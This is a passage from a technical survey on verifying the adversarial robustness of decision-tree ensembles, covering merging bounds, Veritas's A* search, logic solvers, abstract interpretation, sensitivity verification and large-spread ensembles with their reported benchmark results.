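| Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 11.8 s / 19 min | 78% | 18 s / 41 min |
| HIGGS | 79% | 1.29 s / 68 min | 75% | 1.41 s / 59 min |

On ordinary models, the merging bounds were between 66% and 100% of r*. The relaxed MILP's bounds were at most about a third of r*. For the last four datasets in the table, the exact averages come from 50 examples and the merging averages from 500, so the percentages for those datasets are approximate.

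The HIGGS result is surprising for a model with 300 trees. On the robustly trained version, the method merged groups of four trees only once and treated the resulting 75 groups as independent. This probably worked because the radius was so small. Within a few thousandths of the victim's values, most trees have few reachable leaves, so there are few impossible combinations to remove.

The certified radius can also estimate r* better than an attack does. On the ordinary HIGGS model, r* averaged 0.0028 and the certified radius 0.0022, while a hard-label attack needed changes of 0.015, more than five times r*.

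Dynamic programming improved several of the bounds. On the robustly trained HIGGS model, it raised the certified share from 75% to 82% with the same groups, but took three times as long. On the robustly trained MNIST model, one round of merging in pairs followed by dynamic programming gave essentially the exact r* in 7.7 seconds, while two rounds with the simple sum gave 96% in 12.6 seconds. Checking overlaps between neighbouring groups can therefore help more than another round of merging.

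Defenders often want to know what share of test examples a model classifies correctly and robustly at a fixed radius. For the robustly trained MNIST model, the method certified 78% at a radius of 0.2, whereas the model's ordinary accuracy was 98%. The difference includes digits that an attacker could alter to cause a misclassification and safe digits that the method could not certify.

### Other distances

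Wang and colleagues extend the method to every Lp distance. L1 and L2 are harder because the set of inputs within a given distance of the victim is not a box, so pairwise overlap between boxes no longer guarantees that they all share a point within that distance.

Suppose the victim is at (0, 0) and the L1 radius is 1. One leaf requires x1 > 0.6 and another, from a different tree, requires x2 > 0.6. The two boxes overlap, and the attacker can reach either one by moving just over 0.6. But reaching both at once requires an L1 distance of just over 1.2, which exceeds the radius. Under L∞, the distance would be just over 0.6.

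Wang and colleagues therefore add a check. After finding a combination of leaves that overlap, the method computes the distance from the victim to their shared box and discards the combination if it is too far away. This takes O(d) time per combination. (Their pseudocode has the two outcomes of the check reversed. Anyone who copied it literally would discard the combinations within the attacker's reach and keep the others, which would make the certificates worthless.)

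The check applies only within a group, so the bounds are looser than under L∞. Suppose each of the two trees gives +0.8 in the leaf just described and −1 otherwise. The attacker can reach only one of the two leaves, so the highest possible score is −0.2. But bounding the trees separately gives +1.6, because it lets the attacker use the full budget in each tree. With 75 groups, the bound would in effect let the attacker use the full budget 75 times. This problem does not arise under L∞, where the features do not share a budget.

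The loss was small on the models that Wang and colleagues tested. These were ensembles of 20 trees on five datasets. The method merged the trees in groups of three over two rounds, which left three groups. On four datasets, the share of examples that were misclassified or uncertified under L1 was the same as with the exact solver. On the fifth, handwritten 2s and 6s, it was 8.8% instead of 8.6%. The method was 2 to 8 times faster, but the exact solver needed less than a tenth of a second per example on all the models. The tests do not show how loose the L1 bounds become with hundreds of trees, where many groups would remain unmerged.

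### Where merging stalls

The work can grow exponentially from one round to the next. If each tree has ten reachable leaves, a pair of trees has up to 100 combinations, four trees have up to 10,000 and eight have up to 100 million. Overlap tests remove many of these, but often not enough for the merging to finish. Merging 300 trees in pairs takes at most nine rounds, so there are few intermediate bounds. A defender whose computer cannot complete the fourth round has to use the bound from the third.

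Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, also point out that the method does not prioritise the groups where merging would lower the bound. If the best leaves of two trees already overlap, merging the trees cannot lower the bound, but the method still spends time merging them.

Devos and colleagues tested merging on a harder task, finding the highest score of an ensemble under random constraints on the features. The models had 25 to 500 trees, and each problem had limits of 30 seconds and 4 GB of memory. The gap between the upper and lower bounds was at most half the upper bound in only 3% to 11% of cases, depending on the dataset. Part of this gap comes from the lower bound. The original method has none, so they added a crude one, the sum of each group's worst values. The constraints also left between 10% and nearly all of the leaves reachable, usually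 far more than can be reached within a small radius of one input. The results are therefore better evidence about merging as a general verification tool than about its use for robustness.

A more serious limitation for robustness is that merging returns no evasion unless it finishes. Before the last round, a positive bound may come from leaves in different groups whose boxes do not overlap, in which case no input has that score. Once all the trees are in one group, the best combination of leaves has a non-empty box, and if its score is positive, any point in the box within the radius is an evasion. Until then, a defender who wants to know whether an uncertified input is vulnerable has to run a separate attack, such as LT-Attack, or use a search like Veritas, which Devos and colleagues designed to produce concrete examples as it runs.

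## Proving robustness by guided search, logic solvers and abstract interpretation

As before, suppose the victim is negative, so the defender has to show that the highest score within the radius is below zero. Veritas, the search method by Devos and colleagues, builds leaf tuples one tree at a time rather than merging whole groups of trees. It always extends the partial tuple that could still reach the highest score. Other verifiers pass the question to a general-purpose logic solver or divide the input space into regions.

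### Adding one tree at a time

Veritas processes the trees in a fixed order. Each search state is a partial leaf tuple, which has one leaf from each of the first m trees, and the boxes of these leaves all overlap. To expand a state, Veritas creates a new state for each leaf of the next tree whose box overlaps the intersection of the boxes already in the state. A state with a leaf from every tree is a valid leaf tuple, and the search can reach every valid tuple.

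To choose the next state to expand, Veritas uses A*, a standard search method that ranks each state s by

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far, and h(s) estimates what the remaining trees can add. For each remaining tree, h takes the highest value among the leaves that still overlap the state's box, and adds these values up.

This estimate is never too low, because any completion of the tuple must use leaves that overlap the state's box, and h takes the maximum over all such leaves in each remaining tree. It can be too high, because the best leaves of two remaining trees may not overlap each other. The box can only shrink as the tuple grows, so f never rises from a state to its successors. When a complete tuple reaches the top of the list, its f is its actual score and no other state can lead to a higher one, so that score is the exact maximum.

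Take the three trees from the previous section, where the attacker can move x1 anywhere from 2 to 6:

- Tree A gives −1 if x1 ≤ 5, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree B gives +0.5 if x1 ≤ 4.5, and −1.5 otherwise.
- Tree C gives +1 if x1 is above 4.5 and at most 5, and −0.2 otherwise.

| State | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaves yet | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| A: x1 ≤ 5 | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| A: x1 > 5 | +1 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
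| A: x1 ≤ 5, B: x1 ≤ 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| A: x1 ≤ 5, B: x1 > 4.5 | −2.5 | +1 | −1.5 |

The first expansion produces the two states for Tree A. Veritas then expands the state with x1 ≤ 5 because its f is higher, which produces the last two rows. No remaining state has an f above −0.7, so the victim is robust, even though the search has not completed any tuple. Merging needed a second round to reach the same bound.

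Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) describe a later version of Veritas in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*. This version treats a tree as settled once only one of its leaves is reachable. In the example, choosing x1 > 5 in Tree A also settles Trees B and C, so the resulting state is already complete.

### Two bounds and a concrete attack

The highest f in the list is an upper bound on the score at every moment of the search, so a defender who runs out of time still has a valid bound. A lower bound requires a complete tuple. Plain A* can take a long time to find one, because it keeps returning to short tuples with optimistic estimates. To get complete tuples sooner, Devos and colleagues reduce the weight of the estimate:

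f(s) = g(s) + ε·h(s), with 0 < ε ≤ 1

Here ε is a weight on h, not the attack radius. Suppose a short tuple has g = 2 and h = 8, and a nearly complete one has g = 8 and h = 1. Plain A* scores them 10 and 9, so it expands the short one. With ε = 0.5 the scores are 6 and 8.5, so the search expands the nearly complete one instead.

The score of any complete tuple is a lower bound on the highest score. If the tuple's score is positive, every point of its box within the radius is an evasion, which the defender can add to the training data. Each time Veritas finds a complete tuple, it raises ε and reuses its list of states instead of starting again.

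Devos and colleagues also state that the highest score is at most the score found divided by ε. This holds only if no leaf value is negative. In the example above, the highest score is −0.7, and dividing it by 0.5 gives −1.4, which is too low to be an upper bound. Adding a constant to every leaf value can make the rule valid for the shifted score, but the bound then gives less information about the sign of the original score. In practice, Devos and colleagues take their upper bounds from plain A*, whose bounds usually improve faster.

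The search can also reject partial tuples that violate a constraint, such as the rule that exactly one of several yes-or-no features is on. This makes it useful for questions other than robustness. Devos and colleagues used it to find where, outside the penalty area, a shot is most likely to score according to a model of football shots. Some of the locations it found were next to the corner spots. Of the 11 shots from there in the data, 8 were goals, possibly because annotators label a kick from the corner as a shot only if it leads to a goal or a save.

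### Veritas compared with merging and exact solving

Devos and colleagues measured certified L∞ radii on boosted trees for seven datasets. The shares are averages relative to the exact r*, and the times are per example.

| Dataset | Merging: share of r* | Veritas: share of r* | Merging | Veritas | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 57% | 99% | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 37 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 91% | 0.3 s | 6.5 s | 85 s |
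| HIGGS | 46% | 88% | 2.9 s | 1.5 s | 44 min |
| ijcnn1 | 90% | 99.5% | 2.8 s | 0.3 s | 9.3 s |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 84% | 86% | 4.3 s | 2.2 s | 30 s |
| Web spam | 69% | 95% | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 36 s |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 92% | 95% | 0.07 s | 1.6 s | 0.7 s |

Veritas certified a larger average radius than merging on every dataset and was faster on four of them. Devos and colleagues retrained the models with the same numbers of trees and depths as those of Chen and colleagues, which may explain why merging certified only 46% of r* on HIGGS instead of 79%. The exact solver beat Veritas on the 1,000-tree model for 2s and 6s, and Devos and colleagues could not explain why.

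Veritas also gives the defender more control over the running time than merging or the MILP solver. On ten examples from the cover-type data, merging took 0.43 seconds with two rounds and 11 seconds with three. With four, it ran out of its 8 GB of memory after eight and a half minutes. The MILP runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes, because the bounds stay loose until shortly before the solver finishes. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the exact value.

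On smaller models, Veritas often finds r* itself. In an earlier test, Devos and colleagues used an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit and required the attacker to reach a chosen wrong digit. In 99% of 1,260 cases, Veritas found an evasion at one radius and proved that none existed at a slightly smaller one. Since pixel values are whole numbers, the two results determined the smallest change exactly. But in the worst case, Veritas, like merging, takes time exponential in the number of trees.

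### Logic solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether any values satisfy a formula that combines logic with arithmetic. A tree translates almost directly into such a formula. For Tree 1 of the first section, with t1 for its output, it is

(x1 ≤ 5 and t1 = −1) or (x1 > 5 and t1 = +1)

The defender writes one such formula per tree, then adds the constraint t1 + t2 + t3 > 0 and a limit on each feature, such as 4 − ε ≤ x1 ≤ 4 + ε. With a radius of 0.9 around the victim (4, 2), no values satisfy all these constraints, which proves robustness. With a radius of 1.1, the solver could return (5.05, 3.05), which is an evasion. The method is sound and complete, and strict inequalities such as x1 > 5 need no guard value.

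Einziger and colleagues used SMT to verify boosted trees in 2019. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, applied logical reasoning to more general questions, such as which predictions are possible for a partly described input. But SMT solvers tend to be slower than MILP solvers on tree ensembles, sometimes much slower, so Devos and colleagues consider the approach less relevant in practice.

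Propositional satisfiability (SAT) solvers use only true-or-false variables. As in the integer program, one variable per threshold test is enough to determine which leaf each tree reaches. The scores are harder to encode because the solver has no built-in arithmetic. MaxSAT helps by separating the formula into hard clauses, which must hold, and weighted conditions, where the solver maximises the total weight of those satisfied. If the hard clauses describe the trees and the radius, and each leaf's weight is its value, the optimum is the highest score the attacker can reach.

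*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a single encoding for boosted trees, forests with equal votes and forests with weighted votes. Every leaf has a class and a weight, and the ensemble predicts the class with the largest total weight. In one example, a boosted model with six trees identifies iris species from four measurements. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, setosa has a total weight of 0.723. Whatever the other three measurements are, the two rival species can reach at most 0.641 and −0.416, so changing those measurements cannot alter the prediction.

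Izza and colleagues also encode robustness and fairness checks for random forests, and report that their methods often outperform SMT. MILP also tends to outperform SMT, so this result does not show that their methods are faster than MILP.

### Dividing the input space

VoTE, a verifier by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, checks whether a required property holds on each region of the input space where the ensemble's output is constant. To avoid listing every such region, it can first bound the output over a larger region and split that region only if the bound is inconclusive.

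Because the property check is a separate module, VoTE can verify properties other than robustness. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) applies it to ten properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers had used to test neural-network verifiers. The paper also shows that VoTE's computations can run in parallel. But the number of regions can grow exponentially, and VoTE has difficulty with data such as MNIST, which has hundreds of features.

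Silva, a verifier from 2020, uses abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of inputs instead of single inputs. If the set is a box, the first test in a tree splits it into two smaller boxes, one for each branch, and the analysis continues with both. When a step cannot represent a set exactly, it uses a larger set that contains it. The analysis may therefore include impossible inputs, but it is sound because it never omits a possible one.

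Whether the analysis is complete depends on the shapes it uses. Boxes are exact for L∞ because the inputs within the radius form a box and each test cuts a box into boxes. They are not exact for L1. For example, the smallest box around all points within an L1 distance of 1 from (0, 0) also contains (0.9, 0.9), whose distance is 1.8. If the only evasions lie near that point, the victim is robust, but an analysis that uses this box cannot certify it.

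Silva's speed varies widely between models. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) compares it with a verifier for large-spread ensembles, whose thresholds lie far apart, and finds that Silva is very efficient on MNIST but performs poorly on the two other datasets. Silva's published MNIST results also cover an easy case. According to Devos and colleagues, Silva and VoTE check only whether changing each pixel by at most 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, can alter the prediction. They left both tools out of their comparison because neither estimates r*.

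### More than two classes

Most of these methods handle several classes by comparing two at a time. This is correct if any wrong answer will do for the attacker, because the prediction changes exactly when some other class scores higher than the original one. Ruling this out for every other class therefore proves robustness.

It can fail if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, as Devos and colleagues showed in 2024. The target class must then beat all the others on the same input, but the separate comparisons may succeed on different inputs. Suppose the attacker wants class 0 and the scores depend on a single feature:

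| Values of x | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | class 2 |
| x > 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | class 1 |

Class 0 beats class 1 when x is at most 5 and beats class 2 when x is above 5, so both comparisons succeed, but the model never predicts class 0. Now suppose the scores above x = 9 are 2, 1 and 1, so class 0 wins there. The solver may still return x = 4 for the first comparison and x = 6 for the second. The defender would then see the same results as before, although a targeted attack now exists.

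If one of the comparisons has no solution, the target class can never win. The question is also settled if one of the inputs they return receives the target class, since that shows the target can win. Devos and colleagues counted how often neither happens, using 136,000 combinations of an example and a target class. On six real datasets, the comparisons were inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests.

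Devos and colleagues describe these as incorrect results, but not all of them would mislead a defender, who would often be right to conclude from the successful comparisons that an attack exists. That conclusion would be wrong most often on the 26-class letter-recognition data, in 16% of cases for boosted trees and 21% for forests, and almost never for boosted trees on MNIST.

Their remedy is to search over all the classes at once. The new version of Veritas maximises

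score of the target − highest score among the other classes

For a partial tuple, the search estimates the target's score using the highest reachable leaf value in each tree whose leaf is not yet chosen, and each rival's score using the lowest. It then subtracts the highest rival estimate from the target's. Because the target's estimate is never too low and the rivals' estimates are never too high, the difference is never too low, so A* still finds the optimum. Minimising the same expression for the victim's original class checks ordinary robustness in a single search.

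On boosted trees, the new search took 0.15 to 0.84 seconds per case on the real datasets, while the pairwise comparisons took at most 0.02 seconds. Boosted models have separate trees for each class, and each comparison needs only the trees for two classes. A forest's trees serve all the classes, so the new search was sometimes faster there, taking 0.02 seconds instead of 0.21 on the letter data, for instance. The models were small enough to avoid timeouts, with at most 40 trees per forest or 20 per class in boosted models, so these times are weak evidence of how either method performs on large ensembles.

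### From one input to all inputs

A proof of robustness covers one input at a time. Sensitivity verification checks the whole model for any two inputs that differ only on certain features but receive different classes. Such a pair is evidence of unfair treatment if the features are protected attributes such as sex or race, and it shows that some input is open to attack if an attacker controls those features.

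In the three-tree model from the first section, no change to x2 alone flips the victim (4, 2), so that input is robust to changes in x2. But the model is still sensitive to x2, because changing x2 from 2 to 4 in the input (6, 2) changes the score from −0.5 to +1.5, which reverses its sign.

A stricter definition requires both predictions to be confident. One input must have a probability of at least 0.5 + g for the positive class, and the other at most 0.5 − g. In the example, the sigmoid turns the two scores into probabilities of about 0.38 and 0.82. The model is therefore sensitive to x2 for g = 0.1 but not for g = 0.2.

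Ahmad and colleagues (ICLR 2025) proved that sensitivity verification is NP-hard for trees of depth 3 or more. They also built a solver for two-class models that represents the problem as linear inequalities over true-or-false variables (a pseudo-Boolean encoding). *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-hard even when every tree is a stump (depth 1) and only one feature is sensitive.

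Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given set of whole numbers add up to k. Each number becomes a stump that outputs the number if its yes-or-no feature is on and zero otherwise. One more stump tests the sensitive feature and outputs −k + 0.5 if it is on and −k − 0.5 if it is off. Switching this feature changes the sign of the score only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly k. Stumps are easy to verify around a fixed input under L∞ because the features contribute separately, but here the solver also has to choose the values of all the non-sensitive features. If there are only a few of those, the problem for stumps is again solvable in polynomial time.

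The solver from this work, SViM, uses two copies of Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program, one for each input. Tests on non-sensitive features must have the same result in both copies. Three additions speed up the search without excluding any valid pair:

- If no test on the path to a leaf involves a sensitive feature, the leaf's variable must have the same value in both copies.
- These leaves cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so a short extra constraint requires the remaining leaves to produce the whole difference.
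- The solver maximises the difference between the two scores, which guides it towards a valid pair.

Varshney and colleagues tested 1,290 two-class problems with a limit of one hour each. SViM solved all of them, while the pseudo-Boolean solver timed out on 205 and the original integer program on 153. On average, SViM was about five times faster than the pseudo-Boolean solver and eight times faster than the integer program. Allowing up to five sensitive features made SViM faster still, because fewer shared features remained to search. Varshney and colleagues state in the abstract that SViM can handle 800 trees of depth 8, but in their list of test models, 800 trees appear with average depths of 4 to 5, and depth 8 appears with 60 trees.

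SViM also handles problems with more than two classes, and on these it was about 15 times faster than the original program. The original program timed out on 256 of 538 problems, while SViM timed out on none. Varshney and colleagues also adapted Veritas to the task, but their version timed out on all but two problems. Veritas relies on a small radius to rule out most leaves, and sensitivity verification has no such radius.

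Some of these results also appear on Wizwand's leaderboard *Multi-Class Formal Verification on MNIST ori unrobust* (2026). It lists SViM at 76 and the original program at 3,587.97 on PAR2, the average running time in seconds with each timeout counted as twice the limit. These figures match a table by Varshney and colleagues and measure sensitivity, not robustness around one input. The leaderboard also gives both solvers a "success rate" of 0%. This seems to be a misreading of a column in the same table, which shows the size of the score difference Veritas found relative to SViM's.

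### Finding realistic pairs

A solver that can choose any two inputs often returns ones that no real person or object would produce. On MNIST, Varshney and colleagues found a pair of images that the model classified as a 3 and an 8, but both were meaningless blobs. Such a pair is little evidence of how the model treats real digits.

SViM has two ways to stay closer to the data. The first estimates how common each interval of each feature is in the dataset and looks for the pair with the highest product of these frequencies. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which a MILP solver can maximise. Multiplying the frequencies treats the features as independent, so this method can favour combinations of common values that never occur together. The second method uses an SMT solver to find boxes that contain no data points and excludes them from the search.

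Both methods reduced the average distance from the data to the nearest region containing such a pair, and using them together reduced it most. The distance was 0.57 with neither method, 0.26 with the frequencies, 0.31 with the excluded boxes and 0.17 with both.

In one example, a model predicts income from census records, and the sensitive feature is sex. The ordinary search found a pair of records, one male and one female, for an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week and has large capital gains and losses. The data-aware search found a pair for a 46-year-old with a doctorate who works 50 hours a week and has no capital gains or losses. But both records in the second pair list the person as a husband, so the female record is still implausible. The distance measure doesn't detect this because it ignores the sensitive feature.

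### Counting sensitive regions

A single pair does not show how much of the input space is affected. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the cells from which changing only the sensitive features can move the score by more than a chosen amount. In the three-tree model, if this amount is 3 and the change may alter the results of two threshold tests, four of the six cells are sensitive to x1 and none to x2.

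XCount, a tool by Naik and colleagues, represents the trees as decision diagrams, which are compact graphs that share repeated parts. It splits the problem into parts, counts each separately and corrects for regions that appear in more than one. The total is approximate, but the user can set the allowed error and the probability of staying within it. Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and it was about ten times faster than the alternatives, which included general-purpose counting tools.

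They also found that regularisation, which penalises complex models during training, reduces the number of sensitive regions. Every region counts equally, regardless of its size or how many real inputs it contains, so a lower count does not necessarily mean that fewer people or files are affected.

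## Ensembles restricted so that exact verification is fast

The exact verifiers described so far accept any tree ensemble, so each can take exponential time on some models. A defender who also trains the model can choose one that is easy to verify. The simplest option is a smaller ensemble, which shortens the search but leaves it exponential in the worst case. Gerlach and colleagues found that adding trees to a forest has little effect on its robustness once there are enough of them, so a defender may lose little robustness by using fewer.

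*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) instead restricts where the trees can place their thresholds. Exact verification of these "large-spread" ensembles takes polynomial time under every Lp distance if the trees vote by majority.

### Keeping thresholds apart

Verification is hard because attacks on different trees can conflict. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, three trees vote on an input with x1 = 11, and the attacker can move x1 by up to 2. The first tree changes its vote if x1 falls to 10, and the second if x1 rises above 12. The third tree's threshold is 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can flip either of the first two trees but not both, so the majority never changes. A verifier that checked each tree separately would find two vulnerable trees out of three and wrongly report an evasion.

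An ensemble is large-spread for a budget k if any two thresholds v and v′ on the same feature in different trees satisfy

|v − v′| > 2k

With k = 2, thresholds at 12 and 17 are far enough apart, but thresholds at 10 and 12 are not. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart.

If a feature of the victim has the value x, the attacker can only cross that feature's thresholds within k of x. Any two of these thresholds are at most 2k apart, so in a large-spread ensemble they must belong to the same tree. Each feature can therefore affect the victim's path through at most one tree. Attacks on different trees change different features, so the attacker can combine them without one undoing another. Conversely, any change that flips several trees can be split into separate changes, one for each tree.

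The condition is the same for L1, L2 and L∞, because all three let a single feature move by up to k. Under L0 a feature can move any distance, so no two trees may test the same feature.

### Verifying a majority vote

For an odd number of trees, m, the algorithm has three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class. This is zero if the tree already does.
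2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees can be made to vote wrongly within the budget, the victim is robust.
3. Otherwise, combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest changes. The victim is robust exactly when the combined size exceeds k.

The changes affect different features, so their combined size depends only on their individual sizes. It is the sum of those sizes under L0 and L1, the square root of the sum of their squares under L2, and the largest of them under L∞. Step 1 visits each of the ensemble's N nodes once and step 3 sorts m numbers, so the total time is O(N + m log m).

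For example, suppose the victim is (4, 2), the budget is 1 and three trees vote:

- Tree 1 votes negative if x1 ≤ 4.6, and positive otherwise.
- Tree 2 votes negative if x2 ≤ 2.7, and positive otherwise.
- Tree 3 votes negative if x1 ≤ 7, and positive otherwise.

The two thresholds on x1 are 2.4 apart, which is more than 2k, so the ensemble is large-spread. All three trees vote negative. Flipping Tree 1 takes a change of just over 0.6 and flipping Tree 2 just over 0.7, while the attacker cannot flip Tree 3. The attacker needs two votes, so both Tree 1 and Tree 2 must flip. The combined change is 1.3 under L1, about 0.92 under L2 and 0.7 under L∞. The victim is therefore robust under L1 but not under L2 or L∞.

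### Boosted trees and the knapsack problem

In a majority vote all trees count equally, so the attacker flips those that need the smallest changes, but in a boosted ensemble such changes may barely move the score. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the method by calculating, for each reachable leaf, the size of the change needed to reach it and its gain, the amount by which it moves the score towards the wrong class. The attacker chooses at most one new leaf per tree to get the largest total gain within the budget. The victim is robust exactly when this gain is too small to change the class.

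In the paper's example, a tree gives the input (9.1, 0.1) a value of 0.2. Raising x1 above 10, a change of just over 0.9, leads to a leaf with value 0.3, a gain of 0.1. Raising x2 above 5, a change of just over 4.9, leads to a leaf with value 0.8, a gain of 0.6. A second tree, on another feature, could have a leaf that takes a change of just over 4 to reach and gains 0.55. An attacker with an L1 budget of 5 would then do best to combine the weak leaf in the first tree with the leaf in the second, for a total gain of 0.65. The strong leaf would use up nearly the whole budget for a gain of 0.6.

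Under L∞, the perturbation used on one tree does not reduce the budget for the others, so the attacker can reach both the strong leaf and the leaf in the second tree and gain 1.15. Verification then only requires finding the attacker's best reachable leaf in each tree and adding up the gains, which takes O(N) time. The merging method uses the same sum as its loosest bound, but in a large-spread ensemble the sum is exact.

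### Why L1 stays hard

Under L1, the problem remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. The proof uses Subset Sum, as does the hardness proof for sensitivity verification, with m positive whole numbers and a target total of G. Each number s becomes a stump that tests its own feature and outputs s if the feature exceeds s and zero otherwise. The input under attack has the value 1/(m + 1) on every feature, the budget is G, and the model predicts the positive class if the score is at least G.

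Triggering the stump for s uses just over s − 1/(m + 1) of the attacker's budget. The 1/(m + 1) reductions add up to less than 1, so the attacker can only trigger stumps whose numbers total less than G + 1. Changing the class requires a total of at least G. Since the numbers are whole, the total must be exactly G. With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 8, triggering 3 and 5 uses just over 7.5 and succeeds. With a target of 7, no attack succeeds, because even 6 alone scores too little and even 3 and 5 together exceed the budget.

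The paper extends this proof to L2 and higher p by raising the numbers, the budget and the target to the power p, but this does not work. For example, no subset of the numbers 3 and 4 adds up to 5, yet under L2 they would allow an attack for the target 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. The result still holds, because the Knapsack construction for stumps already gives each stump its own feature and covers every finite p above zero.

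### A table over the budget

As with stumps, a dynamic programme can solve the problem when the costs are short whole numbers. Let M(i, q) be the highest total gain from the first i trees with a budget of q. For each tree, the attacker either leaves it alone or pays the cost c of one of its leaves:

M(i, q) = max { M(i − 1, q), max over leaves with c ≤ q of [ M(i − 1, q − c) + gain ] }

The running time is proportional to the number of leaves times the number of budget steps. Under L1, a budget of 0.15 has 150 steps if costs have three decimal places and 150,000 if they have six. The algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time is polynomial in the value of the budget but exponential in the budget's number of digits. For L2, the table uses squared costs and a squared budget. If exact costs would make the table too large, the defender can round the costs down and the budget up,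 which keeps the method sound but makes it incomplete.

The paper's own algorithm runs in polynomial time for L0, which contradicts its statement that L0 is NP-hard too. An L0 cost is the number of features changed, so the table never needs more budget steps than there are features. The hardness proof fails because it represents a number s by a tree that tests s features. A 100-digit number would need a tree with up to 10^100 tests, so the reduction does not take polynomial time.

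### Training a large-spread ensemble

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues first considered training a large forest and keeping only trees that are compatible with one another. Finding a compatible set of a given size is NP-hard. In their preliminary tests, no two trees were compatible, because forests tend to reuse the same important features and thresholds.

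Their algorithm therefore also moves thresholds. It trains two to six times as many trees as it needs and starts from a random one. At each step it adds the tree with the fewest conflicting features, then pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts comparable to the budget. Each push can create new conflicts, so the algorithm repeats the adjustment up to a few hundred times and discards the tree if conflicts remain. To build larger forests, it can divide the features into groups, train a smaller forest on each group and combine them. Training 101 trees of depth 6 for the largest budgets took 137 seconds on MNIST and about half an hour on the web spam data.

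For boosted trees, the team modified LightGBM, a boosting library, so that once a tree uses a threshold on a feature, later trees cannot use any threshold on that feature within 2k of it. Later trees can therefore adapt to the restriction as they correct earlier errors, whereas the forest algorithm moves thresholds after training.

### Accuracy and robustness

The table compares ensembles of 101 trees at the largest L∞ budget tested for all three kinds of model. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose predicted class no attack within the budget can change. Ranges appear where Silva, the verifier used for the ordinary forests, did not finish on every input.

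| Dataset and budget | Ordinary forest: accuracy / robustness | Large-spread forest | Large-spread boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts vs dresses (0.015) | 96% / 50–52% | 92% / 89% | 97% / 88% |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 (0.015) | 99% / 62–72% | 99% / 94% | 99% / 99% |
| REWEMA malware (0.015) | 98% / 78% | 88% / 88% | not tested |
| Web spam (0.0006) | 94% / 81% | 85% / 82% | 97% / 96% |

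On the images, the large-spread forests gain a lot of robustness and lose little accuracy. The tradeoff is much worse on the two security datasets. The malware forest loses ten points of accuracy and gains ten points of robustness, while the spam forest loses nine points of accuracy and gains one point of robustness. Calzavara and colleagues found that the ordinary spam forest relies partly on features whose values cluster near zero. Useful thresholds on such features lie close together, so large-spread trees have to rely on other features.

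Boosting avoids most of this loss. Under L∞, large-spread boosted models were as accurate as ordinary boosted models on all three datasets tested, and under L0 and L1 they lost at most three points. They were also usually at least as robust, though any improvement is a side effect of a condition that makes robustness easy to measure. In one exception, under L1 with a budget of 0.15, the large-spread clothing model was robust on 66% of inputs and the ordinary one on 72%. The team attributes such cases to the large-spread model being smaller.

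### Speed

CARVE, Calzavara and colleagues' verifier for forests, checked the MNIST test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. Silva took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and failed on 190 images, with limits of one minute and 64 GB per image. With ten minutes per image, it still failed on 166 of them. The tools ran on different kinds of forest, so part of the 112-fold difference in time may come from the models rather than the algorithms.

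The tests on boosted trees also used different models for the two sides, matched in numbers of trees and nodes. These are some of the total times for 500 test inputs:

| Dataset | Distance and budget | General verifier | Large-spread verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, 0.015 | 3,448 s (Silva) | 4 s |
| Web spam | L∞, 0.0008 | 2,142 s (Silva) | 4 s |
| MNIST | L∞, 0.01 | 1 s (Silva) | 13 s |
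| Web spam | L0, 3 features | 902 s (MILP) | 2 s |
| MNIST | L1, 0.05 | 157 s (MILP) | 8 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1, 0.15 | 39 s (MILP) | 4 s |

Silva was faster only on MNIST, and on the other datasets its time rose steeply with the budget. On Fashion-MNIST, raising the L∞ budget from 0.005 to 0.015 increased Silva's time from 172 to 3,448 seconds, while the large-spread verifier never took more than 12 seconds.

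### A budget fixed at training time

The defender has to choose k before training. The guarantee also covers smaller budgets, since thresholds more than 2k apart are also more than twice any smaller budget apart. A binary search can therefore find r* if it is at most k. For budgets above k, the algorithm stays sound under L∞ but may reject robust inputs, while under L1 it can certify vulnerable ones. For example, if two trees have thresholds at 5 and 5.1 on the same feature and the input is at 4, a single move of just over 1.1 crosses both thresholds, but the algorithm adds the two distances and gets 2.1.

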